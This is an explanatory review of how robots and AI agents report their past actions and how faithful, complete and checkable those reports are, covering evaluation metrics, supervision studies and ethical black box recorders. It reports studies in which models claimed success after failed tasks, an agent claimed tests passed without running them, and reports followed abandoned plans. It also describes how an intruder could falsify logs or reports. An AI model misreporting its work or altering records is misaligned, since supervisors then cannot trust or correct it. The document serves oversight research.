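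A developer can look for the stage at fault by starting from the raw recording and checking each later stage until the bottle is missing. *WorldLines* (2026), a test of memory in household robots, makes this easier by linking each question to the events that contain the answer. It also labels whether the robot observed all of those events, so an evaluator can tell whether missing information was never observed or was lost afterwards.

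### False statements and omissions

A report is faithful if the robot's record supports everything in it, but a faithful report can still be false. The sentence about hand cream is false but faithful, because the record lists hand cream. The sentence about putting the tablets back is both false and unfaithful. If the language model had written that the tablets rolled under the bed, the report would have been correct but still unfaithful, because the record doesn't include this. A similar unsupported statement could be false on another day.

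"I tidied the bedside table" is true and faithful, but the owner doesn't learn about the tablets from it. Whether this counts as an omission depends on what the listener needs to know, so leaving out a fallen magazine would hardly matter.

DeChant and Bauer sorted the errors in their 2022 summaries into four types. When their program turned video frames into a plan and then turned the plan into a sentence, 38% of the summaries had the wrong place, 10% had the wrong action, 8% had the wrong object, and 4% had an extra detail that the input did not support.

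None of the four error types covers something left out of the summary. DeChant and Bauer found that missing words were mostly unimportant details. That is plausible for their simulated chores, in which every action succeeded and no accidents happened, but it would be a poor assumption for a robot in a home.

### Honest errors and falsification

None of the six failures in the table was meant to mislead the owner. Such errors can be very regular. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, had language models control a simulated household robot and end each task by reporting whether it had succeeded. When the robot had to swap a mug and a cube, DeepSeek V3.1 failed in about 75 of 306 runs and reported success every time. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success after some failures. Claude 4 Sonnet completed all 16 of its runs, so it had no failures to misreport.

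The robot then stored these reports in its episodic memory. If someone later asks whether it swapped the mug and the cube, it can find the false report and answer "yes", which matches the record. Shaji and colleagues suggest that a person or a separate model should check each claim of success before the robot stores it.

DeChant and Bauer warned in 2022 that people who come to expect accurate summaries may be unprepared for deceit by someone who has hacked the robot. An intruder who wanted to hide the fallen bottle could edit the finished report, but comparing it with the execution log would expose the change. If the intruder deleted the log entry instead, the report and the log would agree, so the comparison would reveal nothing. The intruder could also change the language model's instructions so that the model never mentioned medicine.

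Accuracy tests give little protection against deliberate falsification by an intruder. If a robot answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly, it will probably be about as accurate in similar conditions when nobody interferes. But an intruder can choose to falsify a fact that the robot would otherwise have reported correctly. Guarding against this requires records that the intruder can't alter.

### Matching words

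The simplest measure of accuracy is exact match, which fails an answer for a single "mug" where the reference answer has "cup". Word-overlap measures give partial credit. ROUGE-1, in its recall form, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. BLEU-1 starts from the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, *p*₁, and reduces it if the answer is too short:

BLEU-1 = *p*₁ · min(1, e^(1 − *r*/*c*))

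Here *r* is the number of words in the reference and *c* the number in the answer. The full BLEU score also counts matching runs of two, three and four words.

Bärmann and colleagues rejected these measures for H-EMV, their system with the history tree, because two correct answers may share no words. If someone asks when an event happened, "at 4 PM" and "in the afternoon" can both be right. The table compares this pair with an invented pair in which the answer is false.

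| Reference | Answer | True? | Exact match | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 PM | In the afternoon | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| I knocked over the medicine bottle and did not pick it up | I knocked over the medicine bottle and did pick it up | No | 0% | 92% | 91% |

The false answer lacks only the word "not". Even the full BLEU score, which takes word order into account, is 74%.

DeChant and Bauer's results show that these scores can change little when accuracy falls sharply. Nearly all of their summaries from plans were free of errors, but most of those from video frames alone contained errors. Yet in rooms from the training data, BLEU-1 fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, and ROUGE-1 from 0.63 to 0.58. In new rooms, BLEU-1 fell further, from 0.89 to 0.78. Even the nearly perfect summaries scored only 0.63 on ROUGE-1, probably because people describe the same chore in different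 words. The two methods had partly different test episodes, but that can't explain this low score.

DeChant and Bauer thought BLEU might be especially useful because it penalises wrong words more than missing ones. But if the reference describes only the tidying, a report that adds a true sentence about the medicine bottle will score lower than one that leaves it out.

### Grading the meaning

Bärmann and colleagues instead sorted answers by meaning into seven categories. The examples below are invented answers to the question "What did you knock over, and when?"

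| Category | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The medicine bottle, at 10:42. | Fully correct |
| **Correctly summarised** | The medicine bottle, this morning. | Fully correct |
| **Correct, with too much detail** | The medicine bottle, at 10:42 and 17 seconds. | Fully correct |
| **Partly correct, with false additions** | The medicine bottle, at 10:42, and I put the tablets back. | Partly correct |
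| **Partly correct, with facts missing** | The medicine bottle. | Partly correct |
| **Wrong** | The lamp, at 9:15. | Wrong |
| **No answer** | The kitchen floor is dry. | Wrong |

The categories handle "in the afternoon" well, but they don't reflect how much harm an error could do. An owner who hears that the robot put the tablets back won't look under the bed, while one who hears only "the medicine bottle" probably will. Both answers count as partly correct, so a score that includes partly correct answers may include some that are more dangerous than no answer.

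Bärmann and colleagues had GPT-4o sort thousands of answers because sorting them by hand would have cost too much. They labelled 60 answers for it to use as examples and used another 100 to adjust its instructions. On 200 further answers, GPT-4o chose the same broad category as a person 88% of the time. It did best on wrong answers and worst on partly correct ones.

The 12% disagreement is partly due to the categories themselves, since people also disagree about them. Two of the researchers labelled the same answers independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

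κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people each call half of the answers right and half wrong at random, they will agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The researchers' agreement (κ) was 0.66 on 110 answers, including partly correct ones. It rose to 0.91 when they considered only "correct" and "wrong", but this covered 68 answers. The other 42 were presumably those that at least one researcher had called partly correct, so the higher figure leaves out the hardest cases.

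The 88% can't be compared directly with these values because it includes agreement by chance. If correct, partly correct and wrong answers were equally common, a κ of 0.66 would mean the two researchers agreed on about 77% of them. GPT-4o may therefore have matched a person's labels about as well as another person would. Its labels are then good enough to show large differences between systems, but not a difference of two or three points.

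*REMem* (2026) reports a similar check on answers about past conversations. A language-model judge agreed with people on 93 of 100 answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs, compared with 0.42 for BLEU-1. In five of the seven disagreements, the judge wrongly accepted an answer that contained an incomplete list or a mistake about time. A judge might likewise accept a robot's report that it knocked over a glass when it had knocked over a glass and a bottle.

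### Checking the report against the room

A simulator records the state of every object, so a program can check a robot's report against that record without a reference answer or a judge. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a test called VIGIL. The model controlling the robot receives only camera images, with no signal that an action has worked. It ends each task by reporting a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open", and a program compares this with the hidden state of the simulated house.

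The test scores the work and the report separately. GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 29.2% of 1,000 tasks, and both achieved it and reported it correctly in 24.7%. In the tasks that only required reporting the state of a visible object, such as whether a lamp was on, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 90.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 45.6%.

A robot that fails gets no credit in the combined score, whether it reports failure or success, so Chen, Fang and colleagues count false reports separately. Each report includes a status and a short written summary, but the program checks only the status. If the robot turned on the lamp, knocked over the medicine bottle and reported "success", it would get full marks.

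### What nobody asked about

None of these measures detects an omission unless the question or the reference covers it. Suppose the owner asks which surfaces the robot tidied, and the reference answer is "the bedside table and the shelf". The same answer from the robot passes an exact-match test, gets full marks for word overlap, and falls into the "correct" category. A person or model grading it has no reason to consider whether the robot left out something about tablets.

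One could instead give a judge the whole record and ask whether the report leaves out anything important. The most direct test of this idea comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest. Language models read the consultation transcript and scored the notes.

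The eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it had added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% when it had missing facts (chance is 50%). Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimising the instructions didn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues suggest that missing facts are harder to detect because they leave no text for the judge to check.

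Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, helped detect omissions. A program that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. A model that did the whole procedure in one call flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, so even this better method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods failed when another part of the note repeated the missing fact.

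A robot could use the same approach by listing the events in its log, including the contact at 10:42, and checking each against the report. It would first need to decide which events matter, since a log records far more details than a medical consultation contains. Fox and colleagues found that two leading models hardly agreed on how important the same details were (κ = 0.18). A different pair that followed written grading rules reached 0.66 on another set of details. A robot's developers might therefore do better to write down which events always matter, such as any contact with medicine, glass or a person, than to ask a model which ones seem important.

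*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could find text that had been removed from a document. The models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A robot's selection program could leave similar markers, such as "10:42, contact with an object, not described", because it can identify which stretches of the recording it skipped. A doctor's assistant program can't add them afterwards because it has no record of what is missing. The markers would help readers spot events that the selection program left out, but not events that the robot's sensors missed.

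### What the robot's working notes leave out

The notes a model writes while controlling a robot may omit a hazard that the model can recognise. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra household instructions with an obvious danger, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. When Grover asked the model whether it would carry them out, every answer named the harm. While the model controlled a robot arm, its notes and reasoning summaries mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls (0.6%), but mentioned grasping in 95%.

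This study was small, with 15 trials of one model on one robot arm. The model's provider returned a reasoning summary for only 49% of the calls, and these summaries may not reflect what drove the model's choices. A program used keywords to find mentions of harm, and one person checked them.

Grover did not have the model write reports afterwards, but a report based only on such notes would probably describe how the robot grasped the knife and leave out the danger to a child. The tidying robot's notes might likewise record that its gripper had cleared the table and not mention the tablets. A program could ask a direct question after each job, such as whether anything in the final images could hurt someone. The model's answers in Grover's study make this promising. However, the model answered before the robot moved, and the instructions named both the knife and the toy basket, so tablets under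 a bed would be much harder to recognise.

### Instructions, links and stated uncertainty

Developers can try to prevent false statements by instructing the language model not to make them. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for humanoid service robots whose instructions for summarising a task forbid "unsupported detail, or speculation". Before the robot announces that it has finished, a model reviews the latest camera image and treats the completed steps in the record as attempts, not proof of success.

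A language-model judge accepted the robot's conduct in 91.5% of 164 simulated service tasks with HODAgent and 75.6% with a simpler system, when both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The two systems also differed in memory and planning, so the comparison can't show whether the wording instructions helped. The judge assessed clarity and manners as well as unsupported claims, and failed one robot for announcing its arrival seven times. The researchers had not yet compared the judge's verdicts with human ones.

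The instructions do little to ensure that the summary mentions the medicine bottle. They limit the summary to five short sentences and put the outcome first, which favours "I tidied the bedroom". The judge penalises a robot for leaving out information that the user requested, but the owner didn't ask about tablets.

Another remedy is to link each sentence to the record that supports it. If the robot reports that it knocked over hand cream, the owner can open the image from 10:42 and see that it was a medicine bottle. If it falsely reports that it put the tablets back, there should be no image to link to. But the language model may attach a record that doesn't support its sentence, so a program or person still has to check that the two match.

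The nearest measurements of this kind of support come from systems that answer questions about past conversations. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares four of them and counts an answer as fully grounded only if the source supports every checkable factual claim in it. Depending on the system, 62.2% to 82.3% of answers met this standard. In the best system, 73.6% of all answers were both fully grounded and correct, so roughly one in ten of its fully grounded answers was not correct. A grounded answer could leave out some of the items the question asked for. Links cannot reveal omissions either, because an omitted event has no sentence to attach a link to.

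The robot can also say when it doesn't know the answer. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), 50 people watched first-person videos of indoor spaces and wrote questions for a robot. The researchers reviewed 500 of the questions and found that about 32% could not be answered from the available evidence. A robot that always gives a definite answer would have to guess at these.

Stating uncertainty can help at several stages. If the vision model has low confidence in the label, the robot can report "a small bottle, possibly medicine". If its search finds nothing, "I found no record of anything falling" is safer than "Nothing fell", though a listener may take both to mean the same thing. It could also add that its arm blocked the camera for several seconds at the bedside table, which would give the owner a reason to look. But this works only if the program can detect weak evidence,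 and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success after every failed swap. A robot can also be too cautious. If it always answers "I don't know", it never makes a false statement about the room, so a fair test must also count the questions it declined but had the evidence to answer.

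## Do reports help a supervisor who was not watching?

Even an accurate report is useful only if it helps the person who receives it. Researchers often justify robot verbalization as a means of oversight, because someone who was absent can find out what the robot did and step in if necessary. DeChant and Bauer argued this in 2022, and DeChant and colleagues repeated the argument in 2023. It depends on four premises:

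1. Robots will often work where live supervision is impractical.
2. A full record of their work is too long for a person to review.
3. A summary can carry what matters.
4. A person who reads the summary can correct the robot.

If all four hold, reports let a person supervise the robot by checking on it only from time to time. DeChant and Bauer did not explain how the reader would correct the robot.

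### Is live supervision impractical?

DeChant and Bauer's examples are a robot that repeatedly moves loads of construction material and a program that has hundreds of text conversations with customers in a day. But companies supervise some robots live. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators who spend long periods with camera feeds, for instance from delivery robots, either watching continuously or responding to alerts. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that the company's driverless taxis request guidance from remote staff in certain situations.

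Companies can pay for live supervision, though few people would do so for a robot that tidies a bedroom. Alerts reduce the cost, but they come only when the software detects a problem, and the person who responds still needs to know what happened beforehand. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also cites findings by Wong and Seet that supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce a person's awareness of the situation, while greater automation may encourage complacency.

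### Are full records too long?

A supervisor can review a recording faster than real time. In *What did the Robot do in my Absence?* (Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić, 2024), participants could play a 40-minute robot video at up to eight times normal speed. They took about eight minutes to answer six questions about it, and many of their answers were wrong. At that pace, reviewing an eight-hour shift would take more than an hour and a half.

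Written records have similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company work with a web agent, a program that carries out tasks in a browser. Its step-by-step record was so wordy that participants found it hard to return to after a break. When they used the agent to compare aquarium ticket prices, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong result. One participant read in the record that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

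The law sometimes requires a full record, but that doesn't mean anyone will read it. A supervisor can reasonably skip parts of a long record, but its length doesn't justify deleting it. A language model could search the record for the supervisor, though its answer would be another report, with the same risks of error and omission.

### Can a summary carry what matters?

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions from real software projects. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions.

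This figure alone is not a reason to reject summaries, since a supervisor doesn't need to hear about every file an agent opened. The researchers also had a language model reconstruct each log from its report. By their measure, the model recovered about a fifth of the actions, but that measure mostly reflects the length of the reconstructed list. Even a perfectly accurate list of four actions could score no more than 0.13 out of 1 against a log of 59.

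More seriously, when an agent had departed far from its plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to match the abandoned plan better than the log. The sequence tended to match the log when the agent had followed its plan. Some reports also contained results that the log didn't support. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. A robot with the same flaw could report that it had taken a corridor or put away a cup when it had only planned to.

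The share of actions that reports omitted was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A supervisor could therefore hardly pick out the sessions that needed checking by looking for unusually incomplete reports.

Summaries carry some useful information. In Wang and Srivastava's home-robot simulation, a robot that wrote notes but couldn't read them scored about 20 points lower than one that could, though plain records of sightings were more useful than notes. DeChant and colleagues say that a supervisor can ask follow-up questions to get missing details, but this helps only when the supervisor notices that something is missing.

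### Can the reader correct the robot?

Before correcting a robot, the reader has to recognise that something is wrong. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new display that listed the task's requirements and the web agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

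Links to evidence save time but don't solve this problem. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a display that opens the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the relevant passages. Fourteen people used it to check some answers and an ordinary display to check others. On the answers they got right, they averaged 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display, and they rated checking with HANSEL as less effort. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. That difference could easily be chance, and even with HANSEL, about a third of the agent's errors led to a wrong final answer.

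A supervisor who finds an error also has to choose a suitable correction. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels and gave it new waypoints when they thought it was in trouble. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to, so the same report may lead different supervisors to different corrections.

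The robot can suggest a remedy along with its report. In one set of tests, the system described in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) correctly explained every failure to locate an object, but only 78% of its suggested remedies were right. A novice who followed all of them would make about one wrong correction in five. The researchers had not yet tested whether users found the system helpful.

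A report written afterwards can't stop the robot from breaking a cup, but an owner who reads it can still sweep up the pieces and change the instructions before the next job.

### Thirty people and a search robot

The most direct test of reports for intermittent supervision is a 2025 journal study by Katuwandeniya and colleagues. Thirty people reviewed 40-minute recordings from the front cameras of a four-legged robot and an all-terrain robot, which had searched underground spaces for objects. Each recording came with six multiple-choice questions, three about objects, such as how many blue barrels there were, and three about events, such as the order of the robot's actions. The researchers counted "Not sure" as wrong.

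Everyone did one task with only the raw video and three with a summary as well. The summary was a short video in one task, a storyboard of still images in another, and text in the third. Half of the people received generic summaries, prepared in advance. The other half typed queries, and the system made a new summary for each:

1. A model called LanguageBind converted the query and every eight-second segment of the recording into lists of numbers that a program could compare.
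2. The program joined the six segments that best matched the query into a 48-second video. For a storyboard, it instead chose four images that matched the query but weren't too similar to one another.
3. For text, the language model VideoChat2 looked at 100 frames of the short video and wrote about one sentence.

For the generic summaries, a network trained on people's ratings of important moments in other videos selected about six minutes of the recording, or 24 images. VideoChat2 wrote about six sentences from 100 frames of the six-minute video, one every 3.6 seconds.

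The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changed the odds of a correct answer:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.584 + 0.549*Q* − 0.301*G* + 0.618*E*

*p* is the probability of a correct answer. *Q* is 1 for a query-driven summary, *G* is 1 for a generic summary and *E* is 1 for a question about an event; otherwise, each is 0. When a variable is 1, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e* raised to the power of its coefficient. For query-driven summaries, this factor is *e*^0.549, or 1.73. The percentages below follow from the equation, and the times come from a separate regression.

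| Material | Odds compared with raw video | Correct, objects | Correct, events | Time for six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw video only** | 1 | 36% | 51% | 474 seconds |
| **Generic summary** | 0.74 (not significant) | 29% | 43% | 445 seconds |
| **Query-driven summary** | 1.73 | 49% | 64% | 630 seconds |

Query-driven summaries made people more accurate but added 156 seconds to each task. Generic summaries had no significant effect on accuracy or time. (One sentence in the paper credits the gain in accuracy to generic summaries, but the coefficients and the conclusion attribute it to query-driven ones.)

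People spent some of the extra time waiting. The system took an average of 9 seconds to make a storyboard, 16 to make a video and 23 to write a text. If people made six queries per task, they would wait an average of 96 seconds in total, though many used the time to read the questions or watch the recording.

The comparison with raw video has a weakness: each condition had its own recording and six questions, and the questions for raw video may have been harder or easier than the others. Comparing the two kinds of summary is safer, since both groups had the same recordings and questions. The odds of a correct answer were 2.6 times as high with query-driven summaries as with generic ones. However, the analysis treats the 540 answers given with summaries as independent, although each person gave 18 of them, so the reported significance levels overstate the strength of the evidence.

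### Why text did worst

A second regression, without the raw-video task, compared the three formats. These are its estimates for query-driven summaries.

| Format | Correct, objects | Correct, events | Time for six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short video** | 51% | 82% | 737 seconds |
| **Storyboard** | 72% | 50% | 612 seconds |
| **Text** | 29% | 56% | 539 seconds |

On questions about objects, the odds of a correct answer were 0.38 times as high with text as with video. Text was also the least popular format in both groups, mainly because it gave people no evidence to check. The formats had different questions, so these gaps may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

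Pictures could also mislead people. One recording showed two blue barrels, but 16 of the 30 people said there was one. When people searched for "blue barrel", the short video often showed only the more prominent barrel. The generic video also left out the second barrel, and neither video gave any sign that one was missing.

Another question was whether the robot had knocked down a door while trying to get through it. The generic storyboard included an image of the fallen door, yet 12 of 15 people answered "No" or "Not sure". A still image can show a door on the floor without showing how it got there. A sentence could explain how the door fell, but only if the system had detected the fall and recorded its cause.

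VideoChat2 had neither the robot's log nor its plan, and by late 2026 it was an old model, so the result is a poor guide to how well people would do with text from a current model that can use those records. The study also didn't test text with supporting images beside each sentence. In the narration study with 24 people, participants identified failures faster with text, video and key frames than with the video alone.

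### Reports and misplaced trust

In Katuwandeniya and colleagues' study, the summaries did not make people overconfident. People were less confident with generic summaries than with raw video, and some suspected that these summaries had left things out. With query-driven summaries, their accuracy rose but their confidence didn't change significantly.

Text from language models can be more persuasive when people have no way to check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

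| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 61% | 53% |
| **An argument for the answer** | 75% | 58% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 68% | 47% |

People were more willing to accept an answer when they saw an argument for it, whether or not the answer was right. Only the version with arguments both for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. With about 25 people in each group, the differences for wrong answers could be due to chance. Still, a robot could include evidence against its own claim, for example by reporting that it put the cup in the sink but that its camera didn't show the cup there afterwards.

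People may also trust a robot's record over their own memory. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a home robot tells its user to take a medicine at 4 PM, although the user remembers the time as 5 PM. Of the 166 who chose one of these times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's.

In some of the videos, the robot also gave details from its records, including that someone had changed the schedule from a tablet through a family account. The share of participants who blamed the user for the conflict was 50% without these details and 22% with them, and 35% of those who heard the details thought that somebody else had changed the information. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% still followed the robot when it gave the details, compared with 73% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants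 accepted the schedule even when they had reason to question it, though they were imagining themselves as the user and had no real medicine to take.

A rise in trust is a poor measure of whether reports help, because a supervisor needs to trust accurate reports and question inaccurate ones, and an average trust rating can't measure whether they do. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 22 of 30 people preferred a mobile robot that explained itself, and trust ratings rose. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations did not increase trust when the researchers controlled for whether the plans were correct.

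### Supervising several robots

According to *Robot Mission Summary with Video Foundation Models*, interactive summaries let one operator manage several robots over long missions. The paper's 30-person study did not test this, because each task used a recording from only one robot.

The study's times suggest that on short missions, a supervisor could keep up with fewer robots using summaries than using raw video. Someone who needed 474 seconds to review 40 minutes of raw video could keep up with five robots by working without a break. At 630 seconds with query-driven summaries, the same person could keep up with fewer than four, though with more accurate answers. On longer missions, summaries should be faster. Watching an eight-hour shift at eight times normal speed takes an hour per robot, while six queries might take little longer than they did for 40 minutes of video.

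The supervisor also has to decide which robot to check first. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs people to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. The method assumes that a supervisor can switch between robots immediately. But someone who turns to a robot after an hour elsewhere has to find out what it has been doing. A report could make this faster, but none of these studies measured how much time it would save, or how many errors people would miss while switching between several robots' reports.

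## What records should be kept behind the report?

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented accident to work out how an investigation would proceed. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen and lies there until a neighbour finds her. Her care robot should have called for help, but the paramedics find it wandering around the flat. If the investigators asked the robot whether Rose had fallen, it could answer that it had no record of a fall. The answer would be faithful, but it wouldn't explain why the alarm had failed.

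In the invented case, an ordinary report would leave out the data that explain what happened. The robot had been losing its connection on and off for 24 hours to the flat's central hub, which relayed signals from the fall sensors in the rooms. The robot's own sensors were producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner regularly wiped them with disinfectant. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably hadn't understood the problem.

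Investigators need records that the reporting system did not write. If a robot answers from a memory that a language model has summarised, checking the answer against that memory only compares one piece of the model's writing with another. In tests by Shaji and colleagues, the robot stored its own false claims of success, so a check against its memory would have confirmed them.

### The ethical black box

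Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist in Oxford, proposed an equivalent for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). An ethical black box records a robot's sensor readings, movements and decisions, each with its date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour and the robot can't change past entries.

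Winfield wanted the law to require such recorders, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* The public may agree, at least about cars. *On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey about a self-driving car that hits a child with no witnesses. Of the respondents, 73% expected a ban on driving software that can't recall what happened.

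Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft standard for the recorder's data in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. Another gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest describe the robot's operation. By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds. It saves spoken or typed commands and the robot's replies whenever they occur.

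For each motor, the recorder can store both the position the software commanded and the position the motor reached. If an arm stopped short of its target, it may have hit something. A plan contains only the commanded position.

The draft also has a field for the robot's decisions, such as turning left, and the reason for each. Manufacturers choose their own numerical codes for decisions, so an investigator needs the manufacturer's list to read them. The reason can be left blank, and a robot that runs on a learned control model may not have one to record. If a language model writes the reason afterwards, the recorder contains another report rather than evidence of why the robot acted.

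Nearly all the fields are optional. A recorder that saved only its own time and the robot's time every two seconds, with the usual record size and checksum, would meet the draft's requirements for robot data. Even with all the sensor fields filled in, it could easily miss a short event, because a half-second contact has only a one-in-four chance of coinciding with a reading taken every two seconds.

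The recorder also offers little protection against tampering. The checksum, a number calculated from the contents of each record, reveals accidental damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so an intruder who changes a record can calculate a new one to match. A digital signature would make the change detectable, as long as the intruder didn't have the key. The draft also allows the recorder to be a software module within the robot's controller, so an intruder who breaks into the controller might also gain access to the recorder.

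When a recorder's storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. Flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. That can be enough for a car because its recorder can detect a crash and save the data. Rose's robot never detected her fall, so its recorder would have kept overwriting old entries while she lay on the floor. The robot's recorder needs enough space to cover the hours before an accident and the time until somebody notices it.

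Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use the recorder to answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot's control system would have to read the recorder. Read-only access would prevent the robot from changing the entries. But if the robot takes its answer from the recorder, a match between the answer and the record shows only that the robot copied the data correctly, and a faulty sensor would make both wrong.

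### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS (2025), the research project behind the draft standard, tried the recorder in a series of mock investigations, beginning with Rose's case, which used a Pepper robot. In the April 2022 pilot, which Winfield (2022) describes in *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation*, volunteers played the injured resident, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager. Two investigators who didn't know the scenario inspected the scene, read the recorder's data and interviewed the witnesses. They correctly worked out the robot's role, as did the investigators in the full exercise that July. The 2023 scenario, which included a software virus, involved a toy robot dog that had distressed a girl. Another team investigated and found out why the dog's behaviour had changed.

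The most informative case is a warehouse accident that the project staged in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes Paul, a worker who lifts boxes while wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame, on his arms. He argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and accuses Paul of pushing him with the exoskeleton's extra strength, which Paul denies. Later, while Paul is working alone, a box falls on his face and knocks him out. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding, but a manager suspects he was upset and made a wrong movement.

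The recorder saved 12 values a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. When Paul fell, every value dropped to zero. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, which supported Paul's account. The organisers had disconnected the exoskeleton as part of the scenario.

They were much less sure about the argument. The data showed no arm movement at the time, so Paul might not have pushed Mike. But an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing Paul's muscle signals, which would have shown whether he tried to move. The recorder also took only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

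Winfield and colleagues call the zeros in the record unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but they report that a fault in the recorder could also produce a row of zeros. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted graphs or a way to play back the movements. In hindsight, they would have read the data before the interviews to ask better questions. They also warned that a data log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. A plain-language report could point them to the second when the values dropped, which they could check themselves.

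Salvini and colleagues argue that investigators should not accept a robot's account without checking it. An explanation produced afterwards may not match how the software made its decision, and a judge who knows little about AI may trust it more than a human witness. In the UK, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. Challenging its output may require help from the manufacturer, which may be a party to the case.

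These exercises show that investigators can use such a recorder, but not how much it helps, because no team investigated the same accident without one. The recorder's developers also staged the accidents. The missing muscle data make the exoskeleton case more realistic, since nobody had planned that failure.

### Separate levels for users and investigators

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, separates explanations for users from records for investigators. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 that a tester can check.

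The lower levels for users cover documentation and training material. At level 3, a user can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs. The levels for investigators cover recording, and at the higher ones the records include the system's decisions and the reasons for them as well as its inputs and outputs.

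The standard doesn't set the level a particular robot must reach, so a robot could score well for users because it explains its latest action fluently, but badly for investigators because it keeps almost no data. Level 3 for users covers only recent activity, so it doesn't require a robot to report on what it did days earlier.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which data to record, such as motor positions or camera images. Other articles require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise.

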